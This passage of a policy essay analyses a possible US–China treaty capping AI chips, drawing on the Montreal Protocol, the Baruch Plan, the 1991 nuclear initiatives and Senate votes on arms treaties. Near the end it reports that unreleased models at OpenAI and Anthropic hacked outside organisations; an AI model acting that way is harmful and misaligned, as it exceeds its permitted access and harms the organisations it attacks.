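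Security concessions could be worth more than metals. Washington would value Chinese participation in nuclear arms talks, or restraint around Taiwan, which would protect TSMC's factories. But linked agreements can fail together. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, although the war had nothing to do with whether the missile limits were working. An AI treaty tied to Taiwan could collapse over a naval incident just when both sides most needed it. Linkage probably works best for concessions that one side can deliver once and for all. It could also work as a threat. Goldstein and Salib would use China's dependence on American technology as leverage, but a threat gives the leader nothing in return for limiting its chips.

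### A share in AI's benefits

Plan A promises everyone a share of the gains from safer AI. The models are available worldwide, and other countries that follow the rules get data centres, access to the models and part of the wealth. In the scenario, the US government also pays each citizen $25,000 a year from 2033, and $1.6 million a year by 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. Zvi considers the economic projections too optimistic, though not crazy, and thinks the plan could still work with much slower growth.

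The leader, though, would judge these payments by how much they added to what it would get without the treaty. A government that expected the same growth from an unrestricted race would see them as its own money, minus whatever it had to share. The promise appeals mainly to a government that expects the race to end badly, or that thinks a treaty would open markets now closed to American firms.

The rival could instead pay the leader directly for access to its models and methods. Chinese users might, for example, pay American firms licence fees that fell as China caught up. But Plan A makes research public, so after a few years the leader would have little left to license. The leader would also have to collect most of the payment at the start, because a rival that already had the methods could stop paying.

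### Paying the owners of idle chips

The United States government would give up the chips, but companies own them. Suppose the leader idles 8 million of its 10 million H100-equivalents, and that each would otherwise earn $2 an hour for 70% of the time. The owners would lose about $98 billion in revenue a year. If the government bought the chips outright at $15,000 each, it would pay $120 billion, a little more than one year's lost revenue. (Both prices are only for illustration. New chips cost more, and a buyer would also have to consider the buildings and power stations that serve them.)

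A purchase would give the government a ready-made reserve, and nobody could withdraw the payment once it was made. Annual rent would be cheaper at first but would depend on Congress renewing it. Either way, American taxpayers would bear the cost unless other countries contributed. If all countries paid in proportion to the size of their economies, the United States would still pay about a quarter. Asking India or Brazil to help compensate Microsoft and Google would be awkward, and a government that thinks the treaty already favours the rich would probably refuse.

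The owners might need less than these figures suggest, because a cap makes the remaining chips more valuable. If customers spend the same total on computing whatever its price, cutting the supply by 80% would raise the price fivefold and leave the owners' revenue unchanged. Their customers would bear the loss. If the government also paid for the idle chips, the owners would earn more than they would without the cap.

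Chipmakers have no such protection. Nvidia and TSMC depend on new sales, so a limit on production would hurt them however high rents rose. Shareholders everywhere would also lose the growth they had paid for. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that Plan A would at first cause a market crash 30 to 50% as large as completely dismantling the chip industry would. Another replied that investors would also see a good chance of the pause ending soon. No fund could plausibly cover such losses, so a government would have to decide which losers to compensate and let the rest bear their own losses.

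### How the Montreal Protocol paid for itself

The 1987 Montreal Protocol shows how several of these inducements can work together. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States, the largest producer, agreed to freeze its consumption at the 1986 level from 1989 and halve it by 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait another ten years and increase their use in the meantime. Governments later tightened the schedule, requiring rich countries to stop by 1996 and developing ones by 2010.

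The United States accepted the earlier deadline because the treaty was an extraordinarily good bargain for it. The Environmental Protection Agency made these estimates of the American costs and benefits, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States acts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | $1,342 billion |
| Other countries join under the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |

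Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths. The United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if nobody else had. When other countries joined, they added another $2.2 trillion to that gain at no extra cost to American industry, and this was its compensation for going first. A leader in AI is in the same position only if it considers the danger great enough to stop alone, as the leader in the earlier example did at a 15% risk of catastrophe but not at 5%.

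The leader, the United States, paid other countries rather than being paid itself. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if China and India joined, which both did. The United States had at first opposed the fund but was responsible for a quarter of the total, or about $60 million. That was a tiny sum compared with the benefits of wider participation. The later Kyoto Protocol on climate could not offer the United States those benefits on similar terms.

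The members also discouraged broken promises by recognising in the treaty that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on receiving the money and technology. Donors therefore knew that if they stopped paying, they would weaken the limits they cared about. An AI treaty could make this link stricter by automatically raising the leader's limit whenever the rival withheld promised inspections or deliveries.

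American industry came to support limits on CFCs because it had substitutes to sell. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had slowed its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it as limits approached. The new chemicals cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them voluntarily, and the treaty created the market for them. Chipmakers could profit similarly if a treaty required chips with built-in monitoring, since every licensed data centre might have to replace its hardware. They would benefit in this way only if the cap left room for replacements.

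The existing CFC producers also gained from scarcity. The American government gave them free production quotas based on their 1986 output, and as supplies shrank they stood to earn billions of dollars from higher prices. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover that windfall. A government that capped AI chips could tax them too, and use the revenue to pay the firms that had lost the most.

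Trade measures penalized countries that stayed out of the treaty. Members stopped importing CFCs from them, and later stopped exporting to them, so a country that refused to join could not expect to take over the market that others were leaving. A similar threat over chips would be strong against most countries, because the United States and its partners dominate both chipmaking and cloud computing, but weaker against China, which has its own chip factories.

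Compliance with the CFC ban was easier to check because CFCs can be measured in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and within a year others had traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell. A secret AI training run leaves no similar trace in the atmosphere for other countries to detect.

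The ten-year grace period is the hardest part to copy. A refrigerator factory in China did not threaten the United States, so the US government could let it run for another decade and lose only some of the environmental benefit. An AI treaty could safely give that much time to Kenya or Peru. But in Gan's main scenario, a rival that kept developing AI while the leader paused would catch up in 12 months.

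## In what order would each side have to act?

Even if both sides accept the terms of a deal, each has reason to want the other to act first. The leader wants inspectors to count the rival's chips before it gives up any of its own, because it can't tell how deep a cut is safe until it knows what the rival has. The rival wants the leader to make its cuts first, because once it has shown inspectors where its chips are, it can't take that information back. A leader with a complete list of the rival's data centres might decide not to cut anything, or use the list to plan sabotage.

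### The Baruch Plan

A dispute over who should act first helped sink the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was operating effectively, with punishments for violators.

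Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then set up inspections. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a Congressional Research Service study (Wu, 1972), even the Soviet side recognised that nothing guaranteed a later agreement on inspection.

American officials had already argued among themselves about the order. The consultants who drafted the technical plan did not want to describe stages, because a schedule would imply that other countries were going to cheat, but the committee above them insisted. One member, the scientist Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted to show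 where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

The resulting plan protected the United States throughout. The authority would begin by surveying and taking control of the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits, and none of its first steps would affect American bomb factories. If the plan broke down midway, the plants would still be on American soil. According to the consultants' report, quoted in Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Abolition Scenarios*, the United States could then "take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare".

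Soviet negotiators kept asking when the United States would eliminate its bombs, but it never gave a date or specific criteria. It said only that it would do so once the safeguards clearly provided security for everyone. President Truman had told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the United States was sure that nobody else could arm against it. In December 1946, ten of the commission's 12 members approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

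A better schedule might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build an atomic bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. In November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that Soviet diplomats seemed to oppose all verification, Stalin let them add permanent international control to their proposals. But they still refused to let inspectors stay in the country permanently.

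Still, the American offer was easy to refuse, because a suspicious rival would have had to reveal its uranium at the start in return for a promise with no date. An AI treaty would repeat the mistake if it sent inspectors into Chinese data centres but let Washington delay the American cuts until it felt safe.

### Bush goes first in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush tried the opposite approach with tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range ones meant for a battlefield or for use at sea. Without waiting for a treaty or inspectors, he announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons, and would stop carrying tactical weapons on surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. Mikhail Gorbachev, whose own unilateral cuts in 1988 had met with suspicion in Washington, answered eight days later with similar pledges.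 Boris Yeltsin extended Gorbachev's pledges in January 1992, after Bush had announced a second round. The pledges by both sides are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas in 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It completed the promised withdrawals in 1992 and the promised destruction, which included about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles, in 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory back to Russia by mid-1992.

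Nobody verified what happened to the weapons after that. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, a gap almost twice as large as the whole American deployment overseas. Russia has published little about what it destroyed. In 2007 a Russian general said that the air force had cut its tactical weapons by 50% and the submarine fleet had cut its own by 30%, but without a starting number these percentages don't show how many weapons remained. The two governments have not agreed on any further limits or exchanges of information for these weapons.

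The initiatives moved quickly because neither side insisted on inspection first and both wanted the same result. As the Soviet Union broke up, Moscow worried most about losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*. Washington had much the same fear. Bush could also risk being wrong, since the United States kept its long-range nuclear forces whatever Gorbachev did. A leader in AI could copy Bush's opening move with chips it could spare, but it would learn nothing about the size of its rival's stock, which is what it most wants to know.

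### Small steps that invite an answer

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed something similar three decades before, under the name Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a meeting at Harvard that the arms race itself gave grounds for hope, because the great powers were used to responding to each other's moves and might respond to restraint as they did to a build-up.

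Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) lists the rules from Osgood's 1962 book. A state announces each step publicly before taking it, says that the step is part of a deliberate policy, and invites the rival to respond. It continues for a considerable time even if the rival doesn't respond immediately, but takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step must be small and reversible enough to leave the state secure, yet large enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

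President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963 is the usual example. Within five days Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests followed that summer. By autumn the exchange was stalling. West Germany and other allies objected, an election year was approaching, and Moscow had begun making offers of its own that Washington would have to answer. It isn't clear that Kennedy was following Osgood. According to the Belfer Center article, he knew the book, but his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy recalled not having heard of GRIT until much later.

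Bush's initiatives only partly fit the theory. He announced them publicly, invited a response and followed up with a second round. But his first step covered entire categories of weapons, and their destruction was hard to reverse.

Osgood's method also becomes less reliable as the steps get larger. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood cites an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between states. A rival that answers small gestures honestly may still cheat when the stakes are higher, and the temptation grows with each round. When Osgood revised his criteria in 1980, he put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first. For an AI treaty, this suggests starting with a unilateral step and requiring inspection before the leader gives up anything it would badly miss.

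### A schedule in stages

As an illustration, suppose that the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and the rival 1 million. The treaty will leave the leader with the 2 million from the earlier breakout example and let the rival keep what it has. The rival's contribution is to stop adding chips and to open its sites. The two sides could proceed in this order:

1. **Declarations.** Each side lists its chips, their owners and their locations.
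2. **Freeze on additions.** Neither side installs new chips, and monitors watch the factories. The leader also seals 1 million chips, as many as the rival owns, and invites the rival to check the seals.
3. **Inspection.** The rival opens its sites, largest first. Each time inspectors have counted another 250,000 chips, the leader seals another million.
4. **Sealed storage.** Inspectors search for undeclared chips. When they have finished without finding a significant number, the leader seals 3 million more.
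5. **Permanent removal.** After several years of compliance, the leader destroys the sealed chips.

Declarations matter because outsiders know where only a small share of the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI, working from public sources and concentrating on large sites, had identified facilities holding only 15% of the world's leading AI chips. They expect declarations to bring most existing chips under control, leaving inspectors to look for the rest. The plan from Scher and colleagues also begins with voluntary disclosure, then moves chips into monitored sites in phases, starting with the largest clusters.

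In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. These are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that they have no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. But the two governments could use the same channel for a first exchange of chip declarations.

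The table shows each side's position at the end of each stage, in H100-equivalents, and what the leader would lose if the rival quit then. It assumes the leader needs 30 days to bring sealed chips back into use. The last column gives the time the leader would then need to finish the forbidden training run of $10^{28}$ operations. The rival, with 1 million chips, would need 293 days.

| Stage | Leader running | Leader sealed | Rival running | Leader's loss if the rival quits | Leader's time for the run |
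|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 10 million | none | 1 million | Secrecy about its sites | 29 days |
| Freeze | 9 million | 1 million | 1 million | 30 days' use of 1 million chips | 32 days |
| Inspection | 5 million | 5 million | 1 million | 30 days' use of 5 million chips | 44 days |
| Sealed storage | 2 million | 8 million | 1 million | 30 days' use of 8 million chips | 53 days |
| Permanent removal | 2 million | none | 1 million | 8 million chips | 146 days |

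From the freeze onwards the leader also loses the chips it would otherwise have added, although the rival does too.

Every million chips in storage delays the leader's response by three days. Its first step would therefore set it back very little, even though that step would take as many chips out of use as the rival owns. This is roughly the kind of step Osgood had in mind. With 8 million chips sealed, the leader would still finish the run more than five times as fast as the rival.

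The main danger to the leader comes from permanently removing its chips. Suppose the rival has hidden 660,000 chips, adds them to its declared million, and starts the forbidden run 60 days before it quits the agreement. It then needs another 116 days after quitting. A leader with its chips in storage would finish first, in 53 days, but one that had destroyed them would need 146 days and lose. The search for hidden chips therefore has to come before the leader destroys its own, however long the search takes.

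The rival is more exposed than the leader midway through the schedule. By the end of the inspection stage, it has revealed its declared sites and cannot undo that, while the leader can still get every chip back within a month. A Chinese negotiator would notice this and would probably ask for seals that are harder to undo.

### Sealing or destroying

Sealing chips means that their owner switches them off and inspectors check continuously that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten's control regime seals any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The leader benefits from being able to get the chips back, but this worries the rival, because a leader that broke the seals could finish the forbidden run in 53 days instead of 146. But inspectors with cameras would see broken seals almost at once, whereas in the earlier example they needed 60 days to discover a secret run.

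The two sides could compromise by making the chips slower to restore. If the leader had to move them to warehouses far from power and networking equipment, and needed 90 days to reinstall them, it would need 101 days to complete the forbidden run instead of 53. The rival would get almost seven more weeks of warning, and the leader would keep all its chips.

Negotiators on the Baruch Plan could not agree on what destruction meant. The commission's majority wanted to dismantle the bombs and use their nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes. A Soviet amendment called only for destroying the weapons, and the American representative objected that the real danger lay in the fuel. With chips, the comparable danger lies in the factories, because a leading state that kept buying could replace 8 million destroyed chips within months.

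Storage can also last much longer than intended. After 1991 some American officials insisted on keeping a significant share of the nuclear warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, according to Sokov and Potter, and the government did not decide to retire them until 2010. A rival that accepts sealed chips as a temporary measure would want the treaty to state the conditions for destroying them.

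### Automatic return to earlier limits

If the rival breaks the agreement, the leader needs a lawful way to take its chips back quickly. Baruch saw a version of this problem in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a punishment, including one for its own violation. He wanted to suspend the veto for atomic matters, but Gromyko refused, and the veto remained one of the main obstacles throughout the talks.

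The treaty would avoid the vote by restoring earlier limits automatically. If a party shut out inspectors or hid chips, the limits would go back to those of the previous stage after a fixed period, unless both sides agreed otherwise. In the schedule above, if the rival expelled the inspectors after the fourth stage, the leader's limit would rise from 2 million to 5 million. If the rival still kept them out, the limit would rise to 9 million and then 10 million.

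The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a rule like this. If a participant complained, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could bring the sanctions back but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which suggests that an automatic rule gets around a veto more easily than it settles a dispute over who broke the deal first.

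A leading state that regretted its cuts might also invent a violation to escape them. The best protection is a trigger that leaves little to interpret, such as a site that has stayed closed to inspectors for ten days. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn AI governance goals into concrete claims that the parties can check. The triggers for moving back a stage need to be as concrete and checkable as the triggers for moving forward. Moving back one stage at a time would also limit the damage from a false alarm.

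The rule is much less useful to the rival. If the leader cheats, the rival can close its sites to inspectors and resume buying chips, but the inspectors will still know what they have already seen. The rule also loses most of its value to the leader once the sealed chips are gone, because a leader that is allowed 10 million chips but has only 2 million must wait for factories to make the rest.

### The cost of waiting

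Going slowly is safer only if the chip stocks aren't growing. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a six-month delay before the freeze would raise the leader's stock from 10 million to 16.1 million. The leader would then have to seal 14.1 million chips instead of 8 million to get down to 2 million. After a year's delay, it would have 26 million, and the rival's 2.6 million would be above the leader's intended ceiling. The response window would also shrink during the delay. Negotiations on the Baruch Plan lasted more than three years, and at today's pace, both stocks would grow almost 18-fold in three years.

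The schedule therefore puts the freeze before inspection, even though the leader would have to stop buying chips before anyone had counted its rival's. The risk seems acceptable because, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. Such a halt could target the fast memory that the chips need, which only three companies make.

Delay after the freeze would instead cost chip owners revenue. By the earlier estimate, they would lose about $98 billion a year on 8 million idle chips, or $8 billion for every month that the search for hidden chips overran. The sealed chips would keep their military value as long as nobody added new ones. If new chips kept arriving, the reserve would gradually lose that value, as Plan A's would. A reserve of 8 million chips is 80% of a stock of 10 million, but it would be only 12% of the 68 million chips that stock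 would become after two years of growth at the current rate.

The leader could preserve the reserve's value by replacing old sealed chips with newer ones of the same total capacity. The rival might object, because newer chips need less space and power to do the same work and would be easier to move and hide.

Each stage therefore needs a deadline as well as a test. Soviet negotiators lost little by talking until 1949, because the American offer had no expiry date and their own bomb programme continued during the talks. In the schedule above, the leader could give the rival four months to open its largest sites. If the rival missed the deadline, the leader would unseal its first million chips and start buying again.

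## Could the leader's government get such a deal accepted at home?

The staged schedule assumes that Washington can make American companies declare their chips, switch most of them off and eventually give them up. A president can promise this to Beijing, but needs Congress's help to bind the companies for long. Senators have turned against several past agreements because they thought the terms favoured other countries or relied on those countries too much.

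### Treaty, agreement or statute

Under the Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. When all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since January 1967, so a treaty needs votes from both.

A president can avoid this vote by making an executive agreement, either alone or with the approval of simple majorities in both houses. Congress could also cap American companies' chips by ordinary statute, with no promise from China. Each route suits a different part of a chip deal:

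| Route | Votes needed | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agreement by the president alone | None | Incident channel, exchange of chip declarations |
| Executive agreement that Congress approves | Majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Freeze on new chips, sealed storage |
| Ordinary statute | The same | Limits on American companies only |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Permanent ceilings, destruction of chips |

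Needing 60 senators instead of 67 is less of a saving than it looks, because the agreement must also pass the House.

A president could probably order the declarations without Congress. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies to report any AI computing cluster capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, though Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Taking chips out of use without Congress would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. A 1961 law also bars presidents from committing the country to limit its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Opponents of a deal would argue that commercial chips count as armaments, though that is debatable.

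A statute would bind later presidents until Congress repealed it, but a president can more easily abandon a promise to another country. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. Informal arrangements lapse even more easily. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the AI talks that the United States and China opened in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the change of president, mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them without support from a technical agency.

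### Senator Jackson's demand for equal limits

Richard Nixon used two of these routes at once in 1972. He submitted the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, to the Senate. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. He sent the Interim Agreement, a five-year executive agreement limiting offensive missiles, to both houses of Congress, and the House approved it by 330 to 7.

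The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States, 2,130 to 1,710 according to a Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in Congressional Record (1972). Nixon's officials considered this safe because the United States led in multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and technology in general. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the Soviet Union, replied that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers".

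Jackson could not stop the Interim Agreement, which only two senators opposed, so he proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits. The analyst Michael Krepon writes in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that few senators could object to such a goal, and that the amendment made Jackson the judge of whatever treaty came next. Nixon's White House backed the amendment, and the Senate adopted it by 56 to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's congressional vote record, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*.

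The amendment was not binding, but later negotiators followed it. In 1974 the two governments agreed on the same ceiling for each side, 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists equal numbers among the main American aims in the SALT II talks that followed. Jackson still opposed the resulting treaty because Soviet missiles could lift heavier loads, so he did not think equal numbers of launchers made the forces equal. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never voted on it.

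Jackson's amendment concerned the final limits rather than the size of the cuts, so a leader could scrap 90% of its chips and still satisfy it. But his later opposition shows how a senator could attack equal ceilings. Because H100-equivalents don't account for memory, a senator could fairly ask whether a million of them in China could do more than a million in America.

### Kyoto and the 95 senators

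In July 1997, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The vote came five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on cuts in greenhouse gases. *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (U.S. Senate, 1997) shows that the other five senators did not vote.

In their resolution, Byrd and Hagel argued that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that made rich countries cut emissions unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. They also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution's preamble, in Congressional Record (1997), lists the harms its sponsors feared, including job losses, trade disadvantages and higher energy costs.

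The Kyoto Protocol failed the first condition. It would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012, while China and India had no targets. Bill Clinton's government signed it in 1998 but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, would not submit it to the Senate until developing countries made commitments. They made none, and George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

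The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* concludes that the United States never ratified Kyoto because the treaty violated the resolution. That seems right but incomplete. Clinton saw no point in asking for a vote he would lose, but unequal terms alone do not explain the opposition. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0, although the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to cut CFCs. The difference was probably the cost. The CFC limits were expected to cost about $21 billion in total, while idling 8 million chips would, on the earlier estimate, cost their owners $98 billion in revenue every year.

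Byrd and Hagel wanted developing countries to "limit or reduce" emissions, which allowed for slower growth instead of cuts. A Chinese promise to stop adding chips on a fixed date would meet the same standard, even if China kept all its existing chips.

### A ban on equal terms that still failed

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty applied the same ban on all nuclear explosions to every country. This suited the leader, the United States, because it would have preserved its advantage in test data. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, about as many as all other countries combined, and had stopped in 1992. President Clinton was the first to sign the treaty, in September 1996.

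Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to take up the nuclear test ban treaty. He wanted the Senate to deal first with changes to the ABM Treaty and with Kyoto, and meanwhile another Republican, Jon Kyl, gathered votes against the test ban. When Democrats demanded action in the autumn of 1999, Republican leaders agreed to a vote within two weeks because they knew they would win. Sixty-two senators asked their leaders to postpone it, but a few opponents insisted on going ahead. On 13 October the treaty got 48 votes, with 51 against, which was 19 short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

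Opponents of the test ban mainly doubted that inspectors could detect very small tests and that the United States could rely on its ageing warheads if it could never test them. The heads of the nuclear laboratories did not fully reassure them about the warheads. A chip deal would raise similar doubts, since inspectors may miss small hidden data centres, and the leader may fear that its sealed chips won't be ready when it needs them. The test ban failed even though polls in 1999 showed that about four in five Americans supported it. Few voters cared enough to punish a senator who opposed it.

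### Wording that could pass

The Senate's record on arms agreements suggests that unequal cuts are acceptable if the final limits are equal:

| Agreement | American limit compared with main rival's | Who cut more | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Equal to Britain's, above Japan's | United States | 74–1 |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Lower, for five years | Neither (a freeze) | 88–2 |
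| INF Treaty, 1988 | Equal (zero) | Soviet Union | 93–5 |
| Conventional forces in Europe, 1991 | Equal between alliances | Soviet-led alliance | 90–4 |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons, 1992 | Equal | About the same | 93–6 |
| Test ban, 1999 | Equal (zero) | Neither | 48–51 |

Of these agreements, only the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States to cut the most, and the Senate approved it with one vote against. Only the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 set a lower limit for the United States than for its rival. It passed because it was temporary and did not limit bombers or multiple warheads, where the United States was ahead. Even so, Congress responded with the Jackson Amendment, which asked that future treaties not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union.

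A drafter could check proposed rules against both Jackson's demand and Byrd and Hagel's first condition. In the table's example, the leader again starts with 10 million H100-equivalents and the rival with 1 million.

| Rule | Is the leader's limit at least as high as the rival's? | Does the rival accept new limits in the same period? |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut by half | Yes | Yes |
| Ceiling of 2 million for both, and neither adds chips | Yes | Yes |
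| Ceiling of 1 million for both | Yes | Yes, though it cuts nothing |
| Ceiling of 2 million, for the leader now and for the rival in ten years | No | No |
| Ceiling of 0.8 million for the leader and 1 million for the rival | No | Yes |

The rule with a 2 million ceiling and a ban on additions looks the most promising for an American president, because its text treats both countries alike and the United States keeps twice as many chips. China would object that the ban locks it into second place. If the ban expired, China could reach parity by building up to 2 million chips, but that is the more dangerous way to get there because it would speed up China's research. The two sides could instead agree to lower the common ceiling to 1 million after five years. This would give China a date for parity, and the American limit would never be lower than China's.

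No wording would avoid Byrd and Hagel's other condition, which concerns economic harm. Senators from states that depend on data centres or chip factories would ask about that harm whatever the ceilings were.

### Who would fight a deal, and who might support it

Chipmakers would have the most to lose, since they depend on new sales. In January 2025, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in a day because investors feared lower demand for chips after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had reportedly trained for under $6 million. A treaty that stopped chip production would alarm investors far more.

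The cloud companies could partly make up for idle chips by charging more for the rest, or through government payments. Their lenders are more exposed, especially those who have financed unfinished data centres and expect repayment from chips not yet installed. A freeze on new chips would affect these loans before it affected any working data centre. In October 2025, for example, Meta arranged about $27 billion of outside financing for a single site in Louisiana.

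Giving up some announced projects would mean losing less than their headline figures suggest. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme, in January 2025. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that actual spending has lagged well behind the announcement. A president could offer to cancel sites that might never have been funded, much as Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap battleships that Congress might never have paid to finish.

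AI developers are divided between commercial interests and fears. More than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed an open letter urging Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Both had disclosed in July that unreleased models had hacked outside organisations. They paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were publicly calling for a slowdown.

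These calls give a president political cover, because opponents can't easily dismiss the warnings as ignorance of the industry. But they do not endorse a chip cap. The letter's signatories did not define the method of pacing, and neither company adopted a formal pause. Anthropic asked for a mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective". Lawfulness is a concern because competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. A government agreement would solve that problem. It could also benefit the leading developers commercially by making it harder for newcomers to catch up, and senators would be right to ask about that motive.

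The armed forces usually want something in return for supporting arms control. In 1972 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, tied his support for Nixon's arms agreements with the Soviet Union to money for a new missile submarine and a new bomber. A Pentagon spokesman explained that because the agreements ruled out superiority in numbers, "we are recommending technological superiority". In 2010 Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking Senate votes for the New START treaty with Russia. For a chip deal, the military would probably ask for more spending on cyber defence and AI research, and for an exemption for its own data centres. The research money might be affordable, but the exemption would give each side a place to hide a forbidden training run. Even full military support may not be enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff backed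 the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, but the Senate rejected it.

### What voters want

Most Americans are uneasy about the speed of AI. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points.

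The answers about priorities may be more useful to a negotiator. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the same poll considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. A president who presented a treaty as a way to keep AI under human control would appeal to a much more widely held priority than an opponent who warned about losing the race.

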